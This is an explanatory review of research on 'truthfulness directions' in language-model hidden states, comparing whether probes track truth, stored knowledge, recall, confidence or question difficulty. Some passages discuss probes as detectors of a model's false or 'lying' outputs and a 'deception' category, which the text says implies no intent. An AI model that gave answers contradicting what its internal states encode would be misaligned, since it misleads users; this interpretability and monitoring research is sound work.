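# Do truthfulness directions in language models track confidence or stored knowledge?

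## What is a truthfulness direction, and how is one found?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. As it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers that don't appear in its output. Since 2022, researchers have reported that a simple classifier given only these numbers can often separate true sentences from false ones, in some cases even where the model's own answer is wrong. They call the line along which the numbers best separate true from false text the truthfulness direction, or truth direction.

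Researchers disagree about what that line tracks. It may track truth, to the extent that the model stored the relevant facts in training. But true statements also tend to be familiar, and right answers tend to come from easy questions and have high probability. A classifier will use any property that correlates with its labels, so the line may track one of these instead. The difference matters to developers who want to catch false answers or push a model toward accurate ones. If the errors they care about are the ones the model makes confidently, a direction that tracks confidence will help little.

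### From text to hidden states

A model begins by looking up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token of its input. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them by addition. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector of token *i* at layer *l* is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

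where *a* is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and *f* is the output of a small network that works on this token alone. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that appears in several of the experiments below, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

The model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. It multiplies that state by a matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. With only three candidate tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

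This procedure doesn't refer to truth, but *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) argues that hidden states should carry information about it because this helps with prediction. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while one that says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to other planets. A model that predicts well should therefore compute something related to the truth of what came before. Most experiments look for this information at the final token of a sentence, because attention runs only backward, so only that position can draw on the whole sentence.

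### Two ways to get a direction from labelled examples

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to decoding brain scans, in which neuroscientists train a classifier to recover what a person is looking at or thinking about. To build a probe, researchers collect statements labeled true or false, run each through the model, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer. They then train the probe on some of these hidden states and test it on the rest, without changing the model.

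Logistic regression is the most common way to fit one. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probe subtracts the average hidden state μ and computes

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* in small steps to raise the probability that the probe gives to the correct labels, and the final *w* is the direction.

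The alternative needs no training at all. Average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-m)\cdot\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so the score measures how far along the line a hidden state lies.

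The two methods can disagree, as in a made-up model with two numbers in each hidden state. Suppose truth shifts the state along the first axis, while the topic of the sentence (cities or chemical elements) shifts it along a diagonal.

| Statement | Hidden state | Difference-of-means score | Logistic score, *w* = (1, −1) | Logistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, city | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
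| False, city | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| True, element | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| False, element | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 | 0.27 |

The true states average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Along that direction, the false city statement, at 1, is higher than the true element statement, at −1. Logistic regression finds a multiple of (1, −1), which classifies all four correctly because subtracting the second number cancels the topic. But (2, 0) better describes how the model's state differs between true and false statements, because adding it to either false state gives exactly the true state for the same topic, which no multiple of (1, −1) does.

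Marks and Tegmark (2023) make this argument in general form in *The Geometry of Truth*, and for that reason prefer the difference of means, which they call mass-mean probing. They also prove that if the true and false states form bell-shaped clouds of the same spread, multiplying θ by the inverse of their covariance matrix (which records how the numbers vary together) gives the logistic direction. On real models, the two methods usually differ only modestly in accuracy. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the best accuracy for logistic regression and a closely related linear method, reasonable accuracy for the difference of means, and weaker results for a small neural network.

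### A direction without labels

Labels are a problem if the aim is to learn something that people cannot check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoid them by using a logical property of truth. They take each yes-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). They collect the hidden states of both versions and subtract from each group its own average, so that the mere presence of the word "Yes" or "No" no longer tells the groups apart. Then they fit a probe *p* that makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

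$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises the probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to one. A probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero. Burns and colleagues call the second term the confidence loss, but "confidence" here refers to the probe's output, not to how strongly the model favours an answer. The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they used whichever labelling scored better in their evaluation.

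### Scoring a probe

Most of this literature reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every right-wrong pair backwards. In the table above, the difference of means scores the true statement higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. The logistic probe has an AUROC of 1.

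AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks answers, so it stays the same if every probability is halved. Halving would, however, make a calibrated probe miscalibrated. A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often answers are right, so that 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, the main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a probe rates 50 answers at 0.9 and 40 are right, and rates another 50 at 0.6 and 30 are right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the error is 0.05.

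A test by Azaria and Mitchell shows the difference between ranking and calibration. They ran a probe on 245 statements that the model OPT-6.7b had written. At one late layer the AUROC was 0.76, but labelling every statement that scored above 0.5 as true gave only 64% accuracy. When they used part of the data to raise the cut-off to about 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

### A statement, an answer, or only a question

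Papers on "truthfulness" feed their probes at least three different things, and the word hides the difference.

A statement probe is trained on declarative sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France," labelled true or false. An answer probe is trained on questions followed by answers, labelled correct or incorrect. *LUMOS* (2026) applies the second set-up to multiple-choice tests. It joins the question to each of the four choices, scores the hidden state at the end of each, and takes the highest-scoring choice as the prediction. Marks and Tegmark deliberately exclude question-answer pairs because, by their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. The two set-ups seem to share some signal. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes only on plain statements, and these probes also separated right from wrong answers to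 exam and trivia questions.

A question-only probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model starts to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) find the direction for this probe with the difference of means. They save the hidden state for each question, let the model answer, and grade the answer. They then subtract the average state for the questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. As few as 160 questions were enough to find a direction that performed robustly.

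A question-only probe can't detect whether a particular answer is true, because its input contains no answer. If a model gives twenty replies to one question, some right and some wrong, an answer probe receives twenty hidden states, which differ wherever the replies do. A question-only probe receives the same hidden state each time and must give every reply the same score, so its AUROC within that question is 0.5 however well it was trained. It can still predict success across questions, sometimes very well. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of each of 444 programming tasks predicted, before the model had written any code, whether its first attempt would pass the tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

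The same ambiguity can affect answer probes when a test pools many questions. Bao and colleagues sampled twenty answers to each trivia question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55% of the answers were right. Among the answers that the probe rated above 0.5, 64% were right. Part of that gain may come from rejecting wrong answers and part from rejecting hard questions, but the pooled figure doesn't show how much comes from each.

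### Early results, and which models have a consistent direction

Burns and colleagues tested their unsupervised method on ten datasets. Its accuracy averaged 71.2%, excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own (adjusted) answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the model UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed high, at 83.8%. However, many of the datasets involved classifying the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article, so "truth" there often meant only the correct label.

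Azaria and Mitchell built a set of 6,084 true and false statements of fact on six topics. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, reaching an average accuracy of 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA2-7b at the best layers. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples, gave about 54%. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so its accuracy shows that information about truth is present, but not that it lies along a line.

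Using simple sentences about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, Marks and Tegmark argued that language models represent truth along a line. They also tested a rival explanation, that the direction separates probable from improbable text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a sentence's truth and its probability is 0.85 for plain sentences about cities, but −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives the highest probability to France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind. The probability of the wording therefore does not explain the direction, but the direction could still track confidence in an answer, which is a different quantity.

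They also tested whether the direction has a causal effect on the model's verdicts. They added it to the hidden states of false translations ("The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'") and measured how much this closed the gap between the model's verdicts on false and true translations. Inference-time intervention, a method for making a model's answers more accurate, also adds directions to hidden states. In LLaMA-2-13B, with training on city sentences and their negations, the difference of means closed 85% of the gap and logistic regression closed 33%, much as the two-number example would suggest. But a difference of means taken from likely and unlikely text, without true or false labels, closed 70%. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on these translations, so this experiment cannot distinguish between them.

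Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had shown that earlier probes trained on plain statements failed on statements containing the word "not", which they attributed to the probing methods. Bao and colleagues attributed such failures to the models instead. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. As a control, they randomized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, and AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the structure comes from the model's training and not from the probe. The pattern across models is clear, but any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar.

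The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. Bao and colleagues probed each model at a single layer, the twelfth or thirteenth in the smaller ones. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranked both affirmative and negated sentences correctly. Layer 12 was in the transition between the two. There, a direction that reverses when a sentence is negated and a direction that doesn't accounted for about equal shares of the difference between true and false sentences. Some of the failures that Bao and colleagues attribute to weaker models may therefore be due to the choice of layer.

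The direction also depends on how the statement is worded. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, they found a direction almost at right angles to the one for the statements alone. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for truth and falsehood across 16 models and found that the two were not exact opposites.

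## How would confidence and stored knowledge look different to a probe?

At least five things vary with the correctness of an answer, and each gives a different reading of the truthfulness direction.

No truthfulness direction could track truth itself, scoring right answers high and wrong ones low on every question, because a model has only the information in its training text and prompt. A more modest reading is that the direction tracks stored knowledge, meaning facts held in the model's parameters. Its score would then be wrong wherever the model had learned a falsehood, and uninformative wherever it had learned nothing.

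The direction could instead track recall, the process by which a model draws on what it has stored about a subject. Recall can produce wrong answers, as when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, which it might do because the two names occur together so often. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) defend this reading in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, arguing that a model's internal states look much the same during errors of this kind as during correct recall.

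Confidence is how strongly the model's answer distribution favours one answer. Researchers measure it by token probability or by agreement between repeated samples. Question difficulty, finally, is not a property of the model at all, since some questions simply resemble those that most models get wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) expresses this possibility by splitting the hidden state into two parts:

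$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}}$$

The public part holds features of the question that any model could extract, such as its topic, while the private part holds states specific to this model, such as whether it retrieved a memory. A probe that uses only the public part should work about as well on another model's hidden states for the same question. If a probe works better on the model's own states, question difficulty doesn't fully explain its performance. But the private part includes both retrieval and confidence, so this comparison can't separate them.

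### Where the five readings disagree

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies wrong answers by whether the model had the right fact stored and whether it was certain. The table below extends this classification to right answers. In "known" cases, the model answers correctly and has the answer stored. "Hesitant" means the model spreads its probability over many answers. Each cell gives the score a probe should assign to the model's answer.

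| If the probe reads | Known and confident | Known but hesitant | Unknown and hesitant (wrong guess) | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | High | High | Low | Low |
| Stored knowledge | High | High | Low | Low if the model stores the right answer, high if it stores a false one |
| Recall | High | Depends on how much the model retrieves | Low | High if a learned association produced the error |
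| Confidence | High | Low | Low | High |
| Question difficulty | Usually high | Depends only on the question | Usually low | Depends only on the question |

All five readings predict the same result for answers the model knows and gives confidently, and for hesitant wrong guesses. Answers the model knows but gives hesitantly separate confidence from truth and stored knowledge. Confident errors separate confidence from truth, and often separate recall from truth as well. Separating truth from stored knowledge is harder, because it takes either an error the model learned as fact, such as a common misconception, or a lucky guess, which is true although nothing in the model supports it.

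The usual training data consist mostly of cases where the confidence and stored-knowledge readings agree. If researchers label a model's own answers, most right answers will come from questions it knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues warn in *Inside-Out* (2025) that a probe may then learn whether the model knows the answer at all, rather than whether this particular answer is right. The common alternative is to pair each right answer with an invented wrong one. But the model would rarely write the invented answer itself, so the probe may learn how likely the model is to write an answer. Gekhman and colleagues describe both as risks but did not measure how much either affects real probes.

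### Knowledge as a ranking

Filling in the table for a real model requires a measure of what the model knows. The early standard was to test whether the model could complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". *Defining Knowledge* (2024) points out that a model may complete one wording correctly and fail on a paraphrase. It also reports that the philosophers and computer scientists it surveyed prefer different definitions of knowledge.

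Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how a model ranks possible answers. For a question *q*, let Ω be the set of all pairs that consist of one right answer *a* and one plausible wrong answer *ã*. Let *S* be any score for an answer that uses information from the model. Knowledge of the answer to *q* is then the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

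The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The model's knowledge of the fact is the average of *K* over different phrasings of the question, and a value of 1 means full knowledge. The measure resembles AUROC, except that it compares only answers to the same question.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how likely the model Gemma 2 9B was to generate each of six answers and how a linear probe on its hidden states scored them.

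| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. By generation probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so *K* is 3/8. When the model is shown each answer and the answers are ranked by the probability that it would call them correct, *K* is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its *K* is 1, even though a cut-off of 0.5 would label all six answers wrong. Across the questions in the study, the probe also ranked more pairs correctly than any score based on the model's outputs.

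Each training pair for this probe contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The model produced the right answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the wrong one by sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The model therefore probably knows the answers to these questions, but the right answer is usually also the more probable one, so the training pairs do not separate truth from confidence. The Volvo example helps separate them, because a probe that had learned only probability would have put BMW first. It is not conclusive, since the word "Volvo" appears in the question and a probe could favour answers that repeat it.

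This test can also be circular, because *K* depends on the choice of *S*. If the probe supplies *S*, then whatever the probe ranks correctly counts as knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the tested facts out of the probe's training data, so the probe can't have learned them there. They used only one phrasing of each question, so they didn't test whether the knowledge holds across phrasings, as the definition requires.

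A measure based on behaviour avoids the circularity. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in at least one context that closely resembles the original source text. It counts the fact as known only if more than half of the model's gradable answers are right on each of four questions about it. Two of the four reverse the fact, such as asking which band first played at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played their first gig. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts in the test, but models at this level could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first.

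The choice between these measures determines whether a hesitant answer can count as known. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and each of ten wrong answers 0.07. The right answer ranks first, so *K* is 1. But if the model answers eight times, as in the experiment by Calderon and colleagues, more than half of its answers will be right only about 6% of the time, so they would almost always classify the fact as not known. A definition that requires most samples to be right depends a good deal on confidence, which makes it poorly suited to separating confidence from knowledge.

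The term "factual recall" is also confusing because it is used in two senses. Calderon and colleagues use "recall" for successful access to a stored fact. Cheang and colleagues use it for drawing on stored associations, whatever the result. If a model has stored "Canberra" but answers "Sydney" because of a strong association, that is recall only in the second sense. The table of readings uses the second sense, so a probe that detects recall perfectly could still give a false answer a high score.

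### High accuracy and good calibration from confidence alone

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is confident about 60, of which 54 are right, and unsure about 40, of which 10 are right. A score that depends only on confidence would be 0.9 for every confident answer and 0.25 for every unsure one.

| | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 54 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Unsure | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |

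The score is perfectly calibrated, because 54 of 60 is 90% and 10 of 40 is 25%. It is also fairly accurate. Labelling answers above 0.5 as right and the rest as wrong is correct for 84 of the 100 answers, compared with 64 if all of them were labelled right.

Pairing each of the 64 right answers with each of the 36 wrong ones gives 2,304 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 54 × 30 = 1,620 of them, and the two answers tie in 54 × 6 + 10 × 30 = 624. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,620 + 312) / 2,304, or about 0.84. But among the confident answers alone, the 54 right and six wrong ones all get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The same is true among the unsure answers.

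A researcher who reported only accuracy, calibration and the overall AUROC could easily mistake this score for a truth probe. Calibration is especially weak evidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) notes that a score that always equals the model's overall accuracy (here 0.64) is also perfectly calibrated.

A perfectly calibrated score can still have grouping loss, which arises when items with the same score have different true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses a decomposition that splits a score's expected error into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. In the example, the average squared gap between score and outcome is 0.129, and none of it is calibration loss because the score is perfectly calibrated. If the hidden states contain information that separates the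 54 right confident answers from the 6 wrong ones, part of the 0.129 is grouping loss, and a better probe could remove it. If they contain no such information in either group, the whole amount is irreducible for any probe on those states.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give a similar example based on question difficulty. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones. Scoring every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but, like a question-only probe, can't rank two answers to the same question. They also found that good calibration didn't guarantee good ranking when they tested nine models on four sets of reasoning problems. Asking a model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error of four methods, 0.005 after rescaling, but ranked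 the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. Using the probability that the model gave to the rating 1 had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but ranked 62.3% of those pairs correctly.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not confidence, because a model can favour the right answer. Comparing answers given with equal confidence solves that problem, but the questions may still differ in difficulty. The choice of comparison can also change how informative the same hidden states appear. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, finds that early in the reasoning, hidden states add little beyond question difficulty when predicting success across questions, but still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

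Transfer to new data also doesn't show whether a probe tracks confidence or stored knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on one dataset and tested them on two others. The probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, while those for Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs. The Llama result makes it unlikely that the probe relies on the content of one dataset, but a probe could transfer whether it tracks confidence or truth.

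### Defining confidence so that the question stays open

The 100-answer example sorts answers into confident and unsure without using the hidden states. Many papers use "confidence" differently. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines it as the estimated probability that an answer is correct. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether a final answer is right and calls it the "confidence probe". *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) also treats a probe's predicted probability of correctness as reflecting the model's confidence.

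This usage is harmless if the aim is only to flag bad answers, but it makes the dispute about truthfulness directions unresolvable. Suppose confidence means the best estimate of correctness that anyone could compute from the hidden state, and a probe perfectly separates the 54 right confident answers from the 6 wrong ones. The probe's output would be the best available estimate, so by definition it would measure confidence. Any signal of correctness would count as confidence, so no experiment could show that a direction tracks stored knowledge instead.

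Neuroscience has the same problem. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, describe a convention of treating a brain region as representing confidence if its activity correlates with the probability that a decision is correct. A truth probe would count as a confidence probe under that convention.

Researchers can test whether confidence and stored knowledge look different to a probe if they define confidence using only the model's distribution over answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) does this by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens and, in classification tasks, dividing by the total for all permitted labels. Researchers can then compare answers with the same confidence and test whether hidden states still separate right from wrong. They also need to use the same confidence measure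 throughout. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, starts from sequence probability but notes that researchers often judge confidence measures by how well they separate right from wrong answers. Choosing the measure that does this best would gradually bring back the circular definition.

Confidence in this sense is about one particular answer, while uncertainty is about the whole distribution of possible answers. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of naming the capital of France, where confidence is the probability of "Paris" and uncertainty depends on how the model spreads its probability over Paris, Lyon, Toulouse and other possible answers. A probe applied only to the question could therefore measure uncertainty but not confidence.

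Even for a fixed distribution, confidence can be measured in more than one way. Compare a model that gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 with one that gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The top probability is the same. The second model looks more confident if we measure the gap between the top two probabilities (0.25 against 0.05), but the first looks more confident if we use entropy, which is lower when a distribution is less spread out (1.23 bits against 1.5). When Li and Ma had people sort dots into three categories and rate their confidence, the gap explained the ratings best. A probe's score might also track the gap, so it could differ from the top probability and still be measuring confidence.

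A defender of the confidence reading could reply that a model's real confidence is an inner degree of belief that its outputs express imperfectly. Matta and colleagues distinguish belief from output, and point out that sampling measures belief only if a model produces each answer in proportion to how strongly it believes it. They used two-step questions to test whether sampled answers behave like coherent beliefs. Supplying the answer to the first step can only make a question easier, but on 31% of questions the reasoning model they studied was less confident after receiving it. Either the model's beliefs are inconsistent or sampling doesn't measure them. The reply may therefore be right, but it can't be tested until its defenders say how to measure belief without using the probe.

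Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ran a test that avoids the circular definition. They asked 15 models to judge claims and defined confidence as how far the probability of "Yes" was from 0.5. They kept the more confident half of each model's verdicts and compared a probe's AUROC with that of the model's own Yes probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 39% of the confident verdicts were wrong, and the median advantage was 0.18 for difference-of-means probes and 0.30 for logistic regression probes. On three datasets where 74–83% of confident verdicts were right, the median advantage of difference-of-means probes was only 0.01 to 0.05. These probes therefore contain information that the Yes probability lacks, mainly where confident errors are common. Part of the advantage may come from the prompt, since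 the researchers left out the chat format that some of these models expect, which could have made their verdicts worse than usual.

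## What is the evidence that truth probes read the model's confidence?

A probe sometimes picks the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) argued in *Cognitive Dissonance* that most of these disagreements arise because either the model or the probe is uncertain, rather than because the model has stored the answer but fails to produce it. They argued that the probe's probabilities are more reliable than the model's for uncertain answers.

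### Why probes beat the models' own answers

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of getting an answer from the open models GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). A query picks the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. An answer probe is a logistic regression fitted to the last layer's final hidden state. They trained a separate probe for each of three datasets: BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, cut down to the right answer and one wrong one) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

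| Dataset | Model | Query | Probe | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The ensemble is a weighted average of the two probabilities,

$$p_{\text{ensemble}} = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{query}}$$

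with λ chosen on 500 validation examples per dataset.

"Cognitive Dissonance" (Liu et al., 2023) sorts disagreements between the probe and the query by how confident each output is. In "confabulation", the query gives a confident wrong answer while the probe's output is uncertain. In "deception", both outputs are confident, but only the probe's is correct. The term comes from earlier papers and doesn't imply that the model intends anything. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the query are each more accurate on a different subset of questions.

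If models often stored one answer but gave another, "deception" should be common. It was rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its queries were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. Liu and colleagues concluded that better calibration on uncertain answers largely explains the probes' advantage over queries.

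Better calibration doesn't raise accuracy by itself. With two options, lowering the probability of a wrong answer from 0.95 to 0.55 improves calibration, but the wrong answer still has the higher probability. Accuracy improves only when the probability of a wrong answer falls below 0.5, and a small correction can do that only if the probability was already close to 0.5.

The ensemble result also rules out the simplest version of the confidence reading, that a probe merely copies the query's probability. If it did, averaging the two would add nothing, but the average beat the probe alone in four of six cases, by almost two points on SciQ with GPT-J. So these probes estimate uncertainty better than the model's output does, rather than just reproducing the output's confidence.

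The probe has an advantage over the query partly because it is trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the query uses none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, querying it beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. They also used only one prompt per experiment and thought better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK, where the queries did no better than chance.

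The gap persists in newer models. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was more accurate than the model on every benchmark, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. The hidden states therefore contain both the model's choice and some information about the right answer that the model doesn't use when choosing.

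### When the model's output already contains the verdict

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where that information is lost. They gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even though it was tested on forms of argument absent from its training data.

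The model's output contained most of this information too. Before the softmax step, the model computes one score for YES and one for NO, and the difference between them had an AUROC of 0.887. The difference was smaller for invalid conclusions but still above zero, so the model always answered YES. Moving the cut-off from zero to a single fitted value raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they shifted the whole set of differences to centre on zero.

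The difference between the YES and NO scores is a measure of confidence. The probe's advantage over it shrank from 0.076 in the 0.6B model to 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model, so in the larger models the probe added almost nothing to the output confidence on this task. But those models were right more than 92% of the time when restricted to YES or NO, so confidence and truth nearly coincided. On the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged wrongly, a probe still gave the right verdict 63% of the time, whereas a probe that copied the model's verdict would have been wrong on all of them.

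A misplaced cut-off might also explain some of the older results. GPT2-XL and GPT-J both scored 61.8% on BoolQ, as they would if both gave the same answer to nearly every question. Liu and colleagues didn't report how well the query probabilities ranked true claims above false ones, so their results can't confirm this.

### Scores that follow "I don't know"

Other evidence comes from probes that predict, before the model answers, whether it will be right. The idea goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues called the predicted quantity P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and ten times labeled "I don't know". They then trained an extra output unit on the model to predict the label.

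Kadavath and colleagues added a new unit to language models and fine-tuned each whole model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. In their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864. This shows that a model can learn to predict its own success. Because fine-tuning changed the whole model, however, the result doesn't show whether the original hidden states already encoded the prediction along a single direction.

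Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six unmodified models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a difference-of-means direction trained on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The direction's AUROC was 0.73–0.83 on new TriviaQA questions, while the models' stated confidence reached only 0.50–0.64. The direction scored 0.73–0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, but only 0.50–0.60 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. As a control, they trained a classifier on the question text alone. It beat the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models but did worse for all six on cities and on famous people's birth years.

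Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. The grader marked these replies wrong, like failed attempts, but the questions that led to them scored lower along the direction than the questions that the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction may also track confidence.

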